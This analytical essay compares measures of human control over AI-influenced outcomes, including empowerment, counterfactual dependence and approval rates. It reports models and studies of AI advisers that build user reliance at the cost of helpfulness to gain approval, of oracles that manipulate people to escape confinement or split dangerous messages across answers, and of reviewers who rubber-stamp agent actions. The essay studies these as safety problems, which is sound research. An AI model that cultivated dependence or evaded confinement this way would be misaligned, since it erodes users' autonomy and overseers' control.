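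Other information measures can miss an influence for a related reason. Simoes and colleagues define one that compares the uncertainty about the outcome before and after whichever interventions the agent intends to make. They point out that an intervention can have an effect without changing this uncertainty. If an AI that always recommended one of two films starts always recommending the other, and the viewer follows it 95% of the time in both cases, the chance that she watches the first film drops from 95% to 5%, but the uncertainty stays at 0.29 bits.

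### How reliance can grow

So far her habit has been fixed, but Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, models a habit that the adviser's messages can change. The paper challenges an old proposal to make a powerful AI safe by letting it only answer questions, on the grounds that people can always ignore the answers. Oberman replies that people may be free to ignore each answer and still come to depend on the adviser over time. For example, a driver asks for directions and checks them at first. Because the directions are usually right, the driver stops checking, and a year later could not find the way alone.

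In the model, ε is the fraction of a person's behaviour that follows the advice. Each round is a mixture of two possibilities:

Next state ~ (1 − ε) × result of her own default + ε × result of obeying the message

With probability 1 − ε she does what she would have done anyway, and with probability ε she does what the message directs. Reliance then changes according to a second equation:

New ε = (1 − δ) × ε + η × (1 − ε)

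η measures how strongly a message builds reliance. Flattering or engaging messages have a high η, and a plain answer can have an η of zero. 1 − ε is the room left for reliance to grow, and δ is the rate at which reliance fades. If every message has an η of 0.01 and nothing fades, a person who starts with no reliance follows the advice 95% of the time after 299 rounds. If reliance also fades at a rate of 0.01, it levels off at 50%.

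Oberman uses a counterfactual measure of the AI's power: how far its messages could move events from the course they would take if the human followed her default without it. This distance is the total variation, the largest difference in any event's probability between the two courses. Over a single round, it equals ε whenever the message directs her to do something other than her default. For the film chooser, the distance is 0.95, which matches the effect of changing the recommendation.

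An AI's message can increase a person's reliance on the AI while recommending exactly what she would have done anyway. The message doesn't change her immediate behaviour, but it makes every later message more powerful. An inspector who checks how far each message moves her from what she would otherwise have done would find nothing wrong with it.

An adviser may have a reason to send messages that build reliance. In Oberman's smallest example, a person chooses each round between a hard task that she values and an easy alternative. Left alone, she always does the hard task. The AI pushes her towards the easy one, and its reward is her approval. It can give its most helpful answer or a slightly less useful message that builds reliance. The reliance-building message immediately lowers her approval by 0.1 units. Starting from no reliance, it also raises ε by 0.01, and each unit of ε adds one unit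 of approval in every later round, because people who already defer to an adviser question it less. The AI discounts future approval by a factor of 0.95 per round, and her reliance returns to zero at the end of the session.

In a session of *n* rounds, a reliance-building message in the first round therefore brings in

0.01 × (0.95 + 0.95² + … + 0.95ⁿ⁻¹)

For 15 rounds this comes to 0.097, less than the penalty of 0.1, so the AI's best policy is never to build reliance. For 16 rounds it comes to 0.102, so the AI does better by building reliance.

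The difference at the threshold is tiny. In a 16-round session, only the first message has a net benefit for the AI, and it raises her reliance to just 1%. The effect becomes large in long relationships. With the same numbers and no resets, the AI builds reliance for 64 rounds and stops at about 47%. If it discounts the future by only 1% a round, it continues for 229 rounds and reaches 90%. At a discount factor of about 0.91 or less, it never starts building reliance. Two copies of the same AI with the same reward can behave differently because one remembers its users for longer.

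These results assume an adviser that plans optimally, and the numbers are illustrations, not measurements of any product. Oberman calls the equation for reliance a caricature. In it, reliance does not respond to the quality of the advice, and the person never decides to rely less. She also cannot use the advice to form her own plan, whereas a real driver might infer from a suggested detour that there is traffic ahead and take a third road.

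The model also assumes that following advice is something that happens to a person, whereas the film example leaves open whether it is something she does. If it is something she does, she has 1 bit of empowerment over the two tasks, however often she agrees. In Oberman's mixture, the advice instead takes effect with probability ε. If ε is 0.95 and the AI always recommends the easy task, her intention to do the hard one succeeds one time in twenty, and her empowerment is about 0.03 bits. The first description fits if she could drop the habit of agreeing, and the second if she could not, but how often she agrees does not show which is the case.

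### How often do people approve what AI agents propose?

The highest published approval rates come from programming. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask for permission before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reported that users approve 93% of these requests, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reported 97%. When the agent presented a plan instead of a single command, users rejected it 39% of the time.

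Those are records of ordinary use, in which most requests are probably harmless and deserve approval. Anthropic therefore also ran a test with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not for what. Only 143 (13.6%) refused the command. About 17% refused when it came early in a session, and about 5% when they had already answered 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers may have been less careful than usual, because they were not working on their own projects and had little to lose. Anthropic also published the results to explain why it was making the automated check the default. Neither point easily explains why refusals fell as the sessions went on.

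People did better in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), a randomised experiment on agents that overstep their task. In its human-in-the-loop condition, participants approved 96 (40.3%) of the 238 overreaching actions that permission prompts showed them. Participants who had written their own permission rules beforehand approved 66.8% of those they were shown, but their rules had already determined which actions reached a prompt, so the two rates are not directly comparable.

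People reviewing finished code approve it much less often, though their approval rate rises slowly. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 11,429 reviews over seven months by 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code changes proposed by AI agents on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Approvals rose from 27.9% in the earliest tenth of the reviews to 42.4% in the latest tenth. Reviewers asked for changes in only 11.2% of the earliest tenth and 5.6% of the latest, and many of the other reviews that didn't approve the code only left comments. The rise in approvals was smaller between the first and second halves of each reviewer's record, from 30.1% to 36.8%.

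General leniency does not explain this, because approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell over the same months. The changes did not get shorter either. But the agents' code may have improved, and the study did not measure its quality. Yu and colleagues lean towards habituation because comments per review fell by 22%, with the largest drop among reviewers whose approvals rose. Better code would also give reviewers less to comment on, which weakens that evidence. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026), a follow-up, analysed the words in the comments and did not find a matching decline in effort, possibly because the shift in approvals is small and the comments are short.

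These approval rates don't measure how much the AI's proposal determined the result, because a user who approves a command may have been about to type it anyway. Measuring the proposal's influence requires changing it and seeing whether the decision changes too.

*Who's Aligned to Whom?*, by Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, reports a trial with 50 professionals who estimate causes and effects from data. Each spent about an hour with Claude Code, working out how an advisory programme had affected a fictional cooperative's farms and whether to expand or end it. The analysis required four judgement calls, such as which measure of productivity to use, and each had two defensible answers. A coin flip, which participants did not know about, decided which answer the agent would favour. The agent had instructions to argue honestly and to change its mind if the data clearly supported the other answer.

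Participants chose the agent's side 86% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The agent's position had an average effect of 72 percentage points, so in at least 72% of the decisions, the opposite coin flip would have reversed the choice. In Oberman's terms, ε was about 0.72. If both positions were equally persuasive, the coin flip transmitted about 0.42 bits to each decision, while the participant always had 1 bit of empowerment over that decision.

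The effect on the final recommendation was less certain. The agent's position on what to recommend shifted the recommendation by 17 points, which could be chance (p = 0.069). In an exploratory analysis, the agent's positions on the judgement calls alone predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. The sample was small, and KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German news report, notes that the researchers registered their analysis plan only after 17 participants had started.

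### Is delegation a form of control?

A defender of the film chooser could say that she has better things to do than compare films. People hand decisions to accountants, doctors and travel agents, and a manager who approves nearly everything a trusted deputy proposes still controls the department. If the film chooser agrees as a deliberate policy, the right counterfactual is about that policy. The films would have been different if she had decided not to delegate.

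The film example supports this reply if we make one change. Suppose the AI has learned her taste and 90% of the time recommends the film she wants. She still follows the recommendation out of habit 95% of the time and otherwise picks the film she wants, which is now often the one recommended.

| | AI never matches her wish | AI matches her wish 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| She watches the recommended film | 95% | 99.5% |
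| Her effective empowerment | 0.43 bits | 0.06 bits |
| She watches the film she wished for | 5% | 90.5% |
| Information her wish gives about the film when the recommendation is unknown | 0.05 bits | 2.28 bits |

She has less control in the second column as measured by her approval rate and effective empowerment, but far more as measured by the link between her wish and the film. The rule that goal revelation cannot exceed effective empowerment doesn't apply here, because its proof assumes that her goal affects the world only through her actions. When an AI already knows her taste, her goal can also affect the film through the AI's choices.

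Used alone, however, the counterfactual about her policy would count nearly all compliance as control, because almost anyone who follows an AI could have decided not to. Empowerment has the same problem with individual acts, since both measures give credit for an option that may never be used. The second column also depends on the AI continuing to serve her. Oberman considers an adviser that always recommends what the person would have done anyway. She loses nothing while this lasts, but her guaranteed value, the best she can secure whatever the adviser does, still falls as her reliance grows.

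How often people agree is not enough to separate delegation from rubber-stamping. It also helps to know whether their refusals are concentrated where they are needed, since someone who delegates well would let routine matters through and stop the serious mistakes. The 39% rejection rate for plans fits this picture. So does a finding from Anthropic's usage data, described in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, that experienced users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt the agent more often. The results for the planted commands suggest rubber-stamping instead, because the testers approved 86% of them, while someone who let routine requests through but watched for danger would have refused most.

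People who delegate should also know that they are doing so. Some clearly do, such as the 62% of Claude Code users who, according to Anthropic, had at some point turned off permission requests altogether or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands. It is less clear whether the analysts in the trial knew. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes the usual division of labour, in which the agent writes the code and the expert keeps the decisions that matter. The trial varied the agent's position on those decisions. More than half of the participants then rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they explained their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments and only 15% mentioned the agent.

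The participants may have found the arguments convincing, and being convinced by a good argument is not the same as giving up a decision. Herdağdelen and colleagues leave open whether participants were persuaded or just went along. But if the coin had landed the other way, most would have adopted the opposite view, and few of their explanations would have shown that the agent played any part.

The most direct test would be to change what people want and see whether the results follow. An experimenter could randomly assign participants different goals and independently vary the AI's recommendations, including some that plainly conflict with the assigned goal. A high approval rate would be compatible with human control if the results followed the goals, but not if they followed the recommendations. The trial with the analysts varied only the recommendations, and the approval records come from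 cases where neither was varied.

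## Can an agent with few options have a large effect?

At the toggle board and in front of the recommended films, people had high empowerment but little say. The reverse also happens when an agent has only one or two options but a great deal may depend on that agent.

### The evacuation switch and the paint chart

Suppose a river is about to flood a city. One agent can flip a switch to order an evacuation. Ten people will die on the roads if it does, and 2,000 will drown if it does not. A second agent picks the colour of a wall in the city hall from a chart of 1,024 colours. Nothing happens by chance.

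The switch gives log₂ 2 = 1 bit of empowerment and the chart gives log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits. Each additional switch adds one bit, so an official who could separately order or withhold the evacuation of ten cities would have only as much empowerment as the painter.

Counterfactual dependence does not separate the two agents. The evacuation depends on the switch, the colour depends on the painter's pick, and each act has a degree of responsibility of 1. Even the average effect can produce a tie. Moving the switch changes the probability of an evacuation from 0 to 1, and picking pale green instead of white changes the probability of a pale green wall from 0 to 1. The switch comes out ahead only if the outcome is a quantity that people value:

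| | Evacuation switch | Paint chart |
|---|---|---|
| Empowerment | 1 bit | 10 bits |
| Outcome depends on the act | yes | yes |
| Degree of responsibility | 1 | 1 |
| Average effect on whether a named result occurs | 1 | 1 |
| Average effect on the number of deaths | −1,990 | 0 |

We could not have worked out from the first four rows that we should count deaths. Someone who cared only about how the city hall looked would use a different scale, and the painter would rank first on it.

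Goal-attainment power has the same difficulty. If every result is a goal, it again gives 1 bit and 10 bits, because its axioms treat all goals alike. Each capability lies between 0 and 1, which Heitzig and Potham see as an advantage because it rules out "utility monsters", beings whose gains are so large that they outweigh everyone else's when utilities are added up. But the same limit prevents an evacuation from counting for more than a colour.

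### Switches and dials

The philosopher James Woodward, who analyses causes in terms of interventions, contrasts a radio's on/off switch with its tuning dial. The switch affects whether the radio plays anything, while the dial affects which station it plays. Philosophers call the dial the more specific cause. According to *Causal selection in context* (2025), a maximally specific cause has several states, and each produces one distinct state of the effect, or nearly so.

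This idea combines the number of states a cause has with how neatly they match the states of its effect, and a cause can score high on one and low on the other. A dial with 20 positions and a different station at each gives 4.32 bits, and one with four positions and four stations gives 2 bits. On another 20-position dial, twelve positions bring in the same station, three bring in a second, and the other five bring in a different station each. Its seven stations give log₂ 7 ≈ 2.81 bits of empowerment, but if the owner turns it at random, it carries only 1.93 bits, less than the four-position dial. An on/off switch has very few states but a perfect match, so one could call it barely specific or perfectly specific. It scores low in bits because a cause with two states can carry at most one bit.

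The case for treating fine-grained influence as the kind of control that matters comes mainly from biology. Waters used specificity to explain why biologists single out DNA among the many causes of an RNA molecule. Changing the DNA sequence changes the RNA in many particular ways, while changing the enzyme that assembles the RNA mostly slows or stops the process. The same argument applies to the evacuation. The switch only starts an existing plan. Whoever wrote the plan chose from thousands of options when deciding which roads the buses take and which hospitals empty first.

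However, the dial works only while the radio is on. Someone with the 20-position dial has 4.32 bits of empowerment over what the radio plays when it is on and none when it is off. A second person who holds the on/off switch never has more than 1 bit, but decides whether the first person has any influence. A cause with only two states can also have elaborate effects. In fruit flies, switching on the single gene *eyeless* activates the genes needed to build an eye.

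I don't think either side can win this argument in general, and some of the literature on disease suggests why.

 

Ross (2015), in *Causal Control*, examines how researchers separate the causes of a disease from background conditions, a choice philosophers had long regarded as arbitrary. Ross argues that researchers select causes by the type of control they offer over the disease, and that the choice has objective as well as pragmatic grounds. On/off control may be enough for someone who wants to prevent a disease, but someone adjusting a dose needs graded control.

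A theory of causation based on fine-grained influence does not necessarily let us judge which of two causes contributes more to an effect. Lewis's last account of causation required a range of possible changes to the cause to produce a range of changes in the effect. Goh (2020) argues in *Strevens’s Counterexample to Lewis’s “Causation as Influence”, and Degrees of Causation* that this account does not properly capture degrees of causation.

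### An AI that can only answer yes or no

Some safety proposals deliberately restrict an AI's options. One example is an oracle, an AI that can only answer questions. Oberman objected to oracles because of the reliance that builds up over many answers, but a single answer can also have a large effect.

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, make the deliberately pessimistic assumptions that their oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, that it wants to escape from confinement, and that at least one message would persuade or trick people into releasing it. Their "low-bandwidth" design lets the oracle choose only from a short list of permitted answers. The designers estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and permit only shorter ones. In the extreme case, the only permitted answers are yes and no, and Armstrong and O'Rourke think it highly unlikely that either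 would lead to an escape.

A yes-or-no answer, like the evacuation switch, carries at most 1 bit. Suppose the mayor asks the oracle whether to evacuate, follows its answer 95% of the time and otherwise does the opposite. The oracle then has about 0.71 bits of empowerment over the evacuation, and answering yes instead of no reduces expected deaths by 0.9 × 1,990 = 1,791. If the mayor instead asks which of two colours to paint the wall and follows the answer equally often, the oracle still has about 0.71 bits, even though no lives depend on its answer.

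Limiting the agent to one bit still helps, because one bit cannot contain a manipulative argument or harmful software. The person asking also knows both possible answers in advance, so she can avoid questions where either answer would lead to something intolerable. She could not check every possible answer this way if the agent could reply with a paragraph.

Armstrong and O'Rourke warn that the worst questions are those where an answer can make an unlikely event likely. Suppose somebody asks an oracle whether a bank will fail this week. If the oracle stays silent or says no, the bank has a 20% chance of failing. If it says yes, customers rush to withdraw their money, and the chance rises to 95%. An oracle rewarded for accuracy would be right 80% of the time by saying no and 95% of the time by saying yes, so it says yes. With one bit, it has raised the chance of failure by 75 percentage points.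 A question is safer if its best answer would be the same had the oracle stayed silent. This question fails that test, because the best answer would then be no.

Their other design, the counterfactual oracle, removes the incentive to make predictions come true by rewarding the oracle only on the rare occasions when nobody reads its answer and an automatic system checks it later. But people still read its other answers and react to them. In a small experiment, Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. Publishing a prediction changed a company's profit to 70% of what it would have been plus 60% of the prediction. A company heading for a profit of 6 made 7.8 if the network correctly predicted 6. The network learned to predict the unread cases almost perfectly, but its published predictions still changed profits by 30%.

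An agent limited to short answers can still convey a lot of information if it gives enough of them. Ten yes-or-no answers can distinguish 1,024 possibilities. Armstrong and O'Rourke consider a designer who trusts messages of up to five bits and asks two oracles for half each of a ten-bit answer. If nobody can verify the first half before the second arrives, each oracle could supply half of a dangerous message. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) repeats an older warning by Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom that isolating a misaligned AI as an oracle guarantees little safety. It adds the case of a defender who asks for advice and learns enough to sabotage the attacker, which reverses their roles.

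### A stop button that people rarely press

An agent may also have a decisive option but rarely use it. Suppose an operator watches an automated factory and presses a stop button on 1% of shifts. The factory stops if and only if she presses it. Her empowerment over whether it stops is 1 bit, and the average effect of pressing is 1. But at her usual rate of pressing, the mutual information between her action and the outcome is only h(0.01) ≈ 0.08 bits, because someone who always guessed that the factory would keep running would be right on 99% of shifts.

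*Direct and Indirect Effects* (Schamberg, Xie and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the same gap with a lottery. Winning has a large average effect on a person's monthly spending, but so few people win that lottery outcomes and spending share almost no information.

To bring the two kinds of measure closer together, Schamberg and colleagues define the effect of one particular act in bits:

Specific effect of x = Σ p(y | do(x)) log₂ [p(y | do(x)) / p(y)]

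Here p(y) is the probability of result y if the agent acts as usual. The formula needs no default action because it compares the act with the agent's usual mixture of acts. When the operator presses the button, a result that usually has a 1% chance becomes certain, which gives log₂ 100 ≈ 6.6 bits. When she leaves it alone, the figure is log₂ (1/0.99) ≈ 0.014 bits. The average of the two, weighted by how often each occurs, is the 0.08 bits.

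| How often she presses | Average information | Specific effect of a press | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of shifts | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| 10% | 0.47 bits | 3.3 bits | 1 bit |
| 1% | 0.08 bits | 6.6 bits | 1 bit |
| 0.01% | 0.0015 bits | 13.3 bits | 1 bit |

Removing the button would be a mistake if the 1% of shifts were the ones on which the factory was about to catch fire. A manager who looked only at the average might remove it anyway, concluding that the operator contributes almost nothing. But a low average is desirable in a well-run factory.

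But the 6.6 bits measure how far the press departs from her habit, not how much is at stake. A button that changes the colour of the factory's sign would score the same if she pressed it equally rarely. Schamberg and colleagues acknowledge that their measure gives neither the direction of an effect nor its size in the outcome's own units.

### An agent with only one possible action

Suppose a pump keeps the river out of the city, and its controller can issue only one command, "pump". As Ruiz-Serra and colleagues note, empowerment over *T* steps cannot exceed *T* log₂ (number of actions). With only one action, the controller's empowerment is zero for any *T*. Yet if somebody removed the controller, the city would flood and 2,000 people would drown.

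The controller has only one action, so the counterfactual measures cannot compare that action with an alternative. They have to compare the controller's presence with its absence. The city's safety then depends on the controller, with a degree of responsibility of 1 and an average effect of 2,000 lives. Empowerment gives a matching result when applied to the same variable, since whoever decides whether to install the controller has 1 bit of empowerment over the flood. The measures appear to conflict because empowerment was applied to the controller's actions and the counterfactual measures to its presence.

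One response is that the controller causes the city's safety without controlling it. Similarly, an arch collapses without its keystone, but the keystone doesn't control the building. Control, in the ordinary sense, requires being able to do more than one thing. If so, zero is the right score for the controller, and the options that count are those of the engineer who designed it or the council that could have it removed.

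Schamberg and colleagues' measure gives a similar result for a chain of messages. Ann sends yes or no to Ben, equally often, and Ben passes it to Carla. Ben and Carla each get the message wrong 1% of the time. Ann's message has a specific effect of about 0.86 bits on what Carla ends up with. Once we know what Ann sent, Ben's contribution is only about 0.004 bits if he passes it on correctly, but about 5.5 bits if he changes it. The measure therefore gives Ann most of the credit unless Ben changes the message. Schamberg and colleagues do not claim this is the only correct way to assign credit.

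Tracing control back to a designer has limits. If the engineer has died and nobody can reach the controller, no one controls the pump today, although it still protects the city. That seems acceptable, since control can lapse while its effects continue. A harder case is an engineer who chose among many designs without knowing what any of them would do. She had plenty of empowerment over the flood but, like the person with the crossed wires, could not deliberately bring about the outcome she wanted.

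It is also unclear which agents have only one action. Given its code and input, any program without randomness can produce only one output. If the code counts as part of the agent, every such program has zero empowerment, even an AI that compares thousands of evacuation plans and picks the best. All the control would then belong to the people who built it, and the measure could not distinguish the planner from the pump controller. One solution is to count an output as an option if the system would produce it for some other goal or in some other situation. This gives the planner many options but still leaves the pump controller with one.

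### Can weighting or grouping repair the measures?

The simplest fix is to count results as one when the differences between them do not matter. If nobody cares about the colour of the wall, all 1,024 colours count as one result, and the painter's empowerment falls from 10 bits to 0. The evacuation switch keeps its 1 bit, so it now scores higher than the painter. But grouping results cannot raise empowerment, so the switch can never score more than 1 bit. A lamp switch also scores 1 bit if anyone cares whether the lamp is on, because grouping accounts for whether a difference matters but not how much.

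Another repair is to weight the goals in goal-attainment power. Suppose each colour has a weight of 1, and evacuating and staying put each have a weight of 1,000. The painter still has 10 bits, but the switch now has log₂ 2,000 ≈ 10.97. Any weight above 512 on each of the switch's two goals would rank it above the painter.

However, the weights also assign high power to people who have no choice. A bystander may live in a city that will evacuate whatever she does. Evacuation is certain, so her capability for that goal is 1 and her weighted power is log₂ 1,000 ≈ 9.97 bits, nearly as much as the painter's. Without weights, she would have log₂ 1 = 0 bits. The weighted formula mixes how much is at stake with how much she can choose.

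A third approach takes the difference between the best and worst expected values that an agent can bring about, rather than measuring in bits. This difference is the average effect of the agent's best act compared with its worst.

| | Empowerment | Empowerment with colours merged | Weighted power | Range of expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evacuation switch | 1 bit | 1 bit | 10.97 bits | 1,990 |
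| Paint chart | 10 bits | 0 | 10 bits | 0 |
| Lamp switch (each result weighted 1) | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |
| Bystander in an automatic evacuation | 0 | 0 | 9.97 bits | 0 |

The range ranks the evacuation switch first and assigns zero to both the bystander and the single-action controller. It does not change with how often an operator presses a button. Its drawback is that it does not distinguish a switch from a dial. Someone who can set a dam's outflow to any of 1,024 levels has the same range as someone who can only open it fully or shut it, provided the best and worst results occur at those two extremes.

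The range also counts acts that the agent would never perform. A bus driver with forty passengers could drive off a bridge, so her range is at least forty lives on every trip, although few people would call an uneventful trip an exercise of enormous power. Leaving out such acts would bring the figure closer to ordinary judgement, but someone would have to decide which acts are realistic, the same problem that Weber's relevant possibilities raised for the film chooser. For an AI system whose behaviour under unusual conditions is unknown, the unlikely acts may be the most important to count.

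## What does randomness do to each measure?

The evacuation switch and the paint chart always did what their users set them to do, but many real controls work only some of the time. In both families of measures, this randomness can lower some scores and raise others. It lowers empowerment and average effect, but it can raise the number of reachable states, an empowerment-family measure, and single-case dependence, a counterfactual one.

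### Two coins in a box

A box has two shutters with a fair coin behind each. Somebody shakes the box, then a person opens one shutter and sees heads or tails. The other shutter stays shut.

She sees heads half the time whichever shutter she opens, so the average effect of her choice on the face is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. Her choice carries no information about the face either, so her empowerment over it is 0 bits. But if we hold the coins as they fell and ask whether the other shutter would have shown a different face, the answer is often yes:

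| Left coin | Right coin | Would the other shutter have shown a different face? |
|---|---|---|
| heads | heads | no |
| heads | tails | yes |
| tails | heads | yes |
| tails | tails | no |

The four cases are equally likely, so the face depends on her choice half the time. If the box holds two fair 100-sided dice instead, the numbers match only 1% of the time, so the result depends on her choice the other 99%. Her empowerment and average effect are still zero.

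Chockler and Halpern evaluate every counterfactual in a fixed context, which consists of the values of all variables determined outside the model. If the context includes how the coins landed, her degree of responsibility for the face is 1 in the two contexts where the coins differ and 0 in the two where they match.

In a second box, both shutters open onto the same side of one coin. Opening the other shutter would always have shown the same face, so single-case dependence is zero. In a third box, the coin stands upright in a clear holder between a front shutter and a back shutter. Opening the other shutter would always have shown the opposite face, so single-case dependence is 100%. Yet a person who can open only one shutter per turn sees heads half the time from either shutter of any box, so she can't find out which box she has, however many turns she plays.

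### Why experiments on her choice cannot tell the boxes apart

Empowerment and average effect depend only on interventional claims, which describe what tends to happen when somebody sets a variable. For the box, these are the chance of heads behind the left shutter and the chance behind the right one.

A counterfactual claim compares two results on the same occasion, but only one of them happens. To know how often her choice made a difference, we need to know how often the two shutters would have shown different faces, and we can never see both on the same turn. Similarly, a medical trial can establish that 60% of patients recover with a drug and 40% without it, but not which of the patients who recovered with the drug would have recovered anyway.

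Experiments do set limits, however. If a result has probability *p* after one act and *q* after the other, the share of occasions on which the other act would have changed whether it occurred lies between

|p − q| and the smaller of p + q and 2 − p − q

For the coins, both probabilities are one half, so the share of cases in which the outcome depends on the action can be anything from 0 to 100%. For the drug, it lies between 20% and 100%. The size of the average effect is therefore the smallest share that fits the experiment. Narrowing the range requires knowing the mechanism, which for the box means opening it.

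A counterfactual measure may give no answer when the chance event comes after the act. Suppose there is a coin behind each of two shutters, and a machine tosses a coin only after its shutter opens. If someone opens one shutter, the other coin is never tossed, and it is doubtful that there is any fact about how it would have landed. Lewis's rule holds the past fixed until just before the act, so it doesn't settle a later toss. A structural model gives an answer only because it is built on the assumption that every chance event already has a value, even a toss that never happens.

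In a computer simulation, single-case dependence can vary with how the program draws random numbers. It is 0 if the code draws one number per turn and uses it for either shutter, like the shared coin, and 50% if the code draws a separate number for each shutter, like two coins. The recorded results have the same statistics in both cases.

It would be odd to say that a person who chooses blindly controls the face, but she could use the dependence to control it if she knew how the coins had landed. Salge and colleagues distinguish an agent's empowerment in the current state of the world from its average over all states. If the fallen coins count as part of the state, she has 1 bit when they differ and 0 bits when they match, or 0.5 bits on average. The average is 0 bits for the shared coin, 1 bit for the clear holder and 0.99 bits for the dice.

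These figures equal the single-case ones because nothing in the box is left to chance once the coins have landed. In a choice between two acts, single-case dependence is the average empowerment the agent would have if it could foresee the chance events. An AI that could see the coins through the lid would have that half bit of empowerment, while a person who couldn't see them would have none.

### The useless lever

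A screen shows a whole number from 1 to 16. Whenever someone pulls a lever, the number changes to a random one, but it would have done so at that moment anyway. All sixteen numbers can come up, so a reachable-state count gives log₂ 16 = 4 bits. Empowerment is 0 because the probabilities are the same whether or not anyone pulls the lever.

The definition of mutual information explains the gap. Rearranged, it splits the uncertainty about the result into two parts:

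H(S) = I(A; S) + H(S | A)

The entropy of the resulting state, H(S), is the sum of I(A; S), which comes from the agent's actions, and H(S | A), the noise that remains once the action is known. When all resulting states are equally likely, the logarithm of the state count equals this sum, so it includes the noise. Empowerment includes only the first term, I(A; S), maximised over the probabilities with which the agent chooses its actions.

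Goal-attainment power with an exponent of 2 is −log₂ 16 = −4 bits, because the numbers come up at random whatever the person wants. Heitzig and Potham relate power with exponent ζ to a version of empowerment that subtracts noise:

Noise-penalised empowerment = max over p(a) of [I(A; S) − (ζ − 1) × H(S | A)]

With an exponent of 2, this is simply influence minus noise. It never exceeds power for a person who always picks the best action for her goal, and in the cases below the two are equal:

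| Device | Influence | Noise | Reachable-state count | Empowerment | Power, exponent 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dial that sets the number | 4 bits | 0 | 4 bits | 4 bits | 4 bits |
| Useless lever | 0 | 4 bits | 4 bits | 0 | −4 bits |
| Screen stuck on one number | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Heitzig and Potham interpret the bottom two rows by treating nature as a rival player. When the screen is stuck, neither the person nor nature has any power over it. When the numbers are random, nature has all the power, which is why they make the scale symmetrical. But a person at the useless lever may not be worse off than one facing a stuck screen, since neither can change anything. The negative score makes more sense as an incentive, because it gives an AI a reason to remove randomness from a person's surroundings.

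The difference matters for AI assistants that maximise a stand-in for the user's empowerment. According to Heitzig and Potham, Du and colleagues (2020) used the variance of the final states that a random policy reaches, because channel capacity is hard to compute. If the whole numbers from 1 to 16 are equally likely, their variance is (16² − 1)/12 = 21.25. A person who turns the dial at random produces that variance, and so does the useless lever, so the stand-in gives both devices the same score.

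Variance also depends on how far apart the results are. A working switch that sets the screen to either 1 or 16 has a variance of 56.25, more than the dial's, although it offers only two results. If the switch's numbers were 8 and 9, the variance would be 0.25. In that case, an assistant that maximised either variance or the state count would swap this working switch for the useless lever.

A stand-in for channel capacity can look reliable in a test world without randomness but fail in a noisy one, because the noise term is zero where nothing happens by chance. Heitzig and Potham say that Myers and colleagues (2024) instead approximate the channel capacity itself by contrastive learning, which trains a network to tell pairs of data that belong together from pairs that do not. At the useless lever, the number on the screen has no connection with what the person did, so an accurate estimate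 of capacity would be zero, but an inaccurate one could still credit the person with control.

### A button that works most of the time

A person can press a button to light a lamp or leave it alone to keep the lamp dark. With probability *r* she gets the result she intended, and otherwise she gets the opposite one. Then

Empowerment = 1 − h(r)

Average effect = r − (1 − r) = 2r − 1

where h(r) is the entropy of an event with probability *r*.

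| Reliability | Empowerment | Average effect of pressing | Range of single-case dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 bit | 1 | 100% |
| 90% | 0.53 bits | 0.8 | 80–100% |
| 60% | 0.03 bits | 0.2 | 20–100% |
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0–100% |

The upper end of each range in the last column applies when a hidden fault sometimes reverses the wiring. The lamp then always depends on the press, even at 50% reliability, but she cannot tell in which direction. The lower end applies when the button usually controls the lamp and otherwise has no effect. At 90% reliability, the button would control the lamp 80% of the time, and a coin toss would decide the remaining 20%.

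Empowerment and average effect always rank two such buttons in the same order, but empowerment falls much faster as randomness increases. When the average effect is small, empowerment is roughly 0.72 times the square of the effect, so halving the effect divides empowerment by about four.

The reason is that capacity measures what a channel can carry reliably over many uses, as Ruiz-Serra and colleagues note. Someone who pressed the 90% button a thousand times could use repetition and checks to send a message of nearly 530 bits with hardly any errors. With the 60% button, each reliable bit would take about 34 uses. She can't use repetition for a decision she makes only once, so the average effect describes her position better. If the 60% button were the evacuation switch in the flooded city, choosing to evacuate would save 398 lives on average, although the switch has only 0.03 bits of empowerment.

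The two measures can rank people differently when someone influences several outcomes. Suppose one doctor can raise a single patient's chance of recovery from 10% to 90%, and a second doctor can raise the chances of ten patients from 40% to 60% each. The first doctor has more empowerment over who recovers (0.53 bits, compared with 10 × 0.029 = 0.29 bits for the second), but the second doctor's treatment adds more recoveries on average (2, compared with 0.8).

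The gap grows with the number of people. If an AI can choose whether each of a million people has a 49.5% or 50.5% chance of deciding yes, its empowerment over those decisions is about 72 bits, the same as that of an agent who reliably dictates 72 people's decisions. The AI's average effect, however, is 10,000 decisions. Empowerment gives little weight to weak influence over many people, which could be a serious fault when one system talks to millions.

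### A choice between two coin tosses

Empowerment can stay the same when the results of a person's choices become less certain, although in the examples so far more noise meant less empowerment. One of Heitzig and Potham's two people chooses between two certain results, and the other chooses between two coin tosses with different pairs of results. In both cases the result shows which option the person took, so both people have 1 bit of empowerment. The second person's four possible results have 2 bits of uncertainty in total, of which 1 bit is her influence and 1 bit is noise.

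A reachable-state count therefore gives the second person 2 bits, twice the first person's score. Goal-attainment power with an exponent of 2 reverses the ranking, giving her 0 bits and the first person 1 bit.

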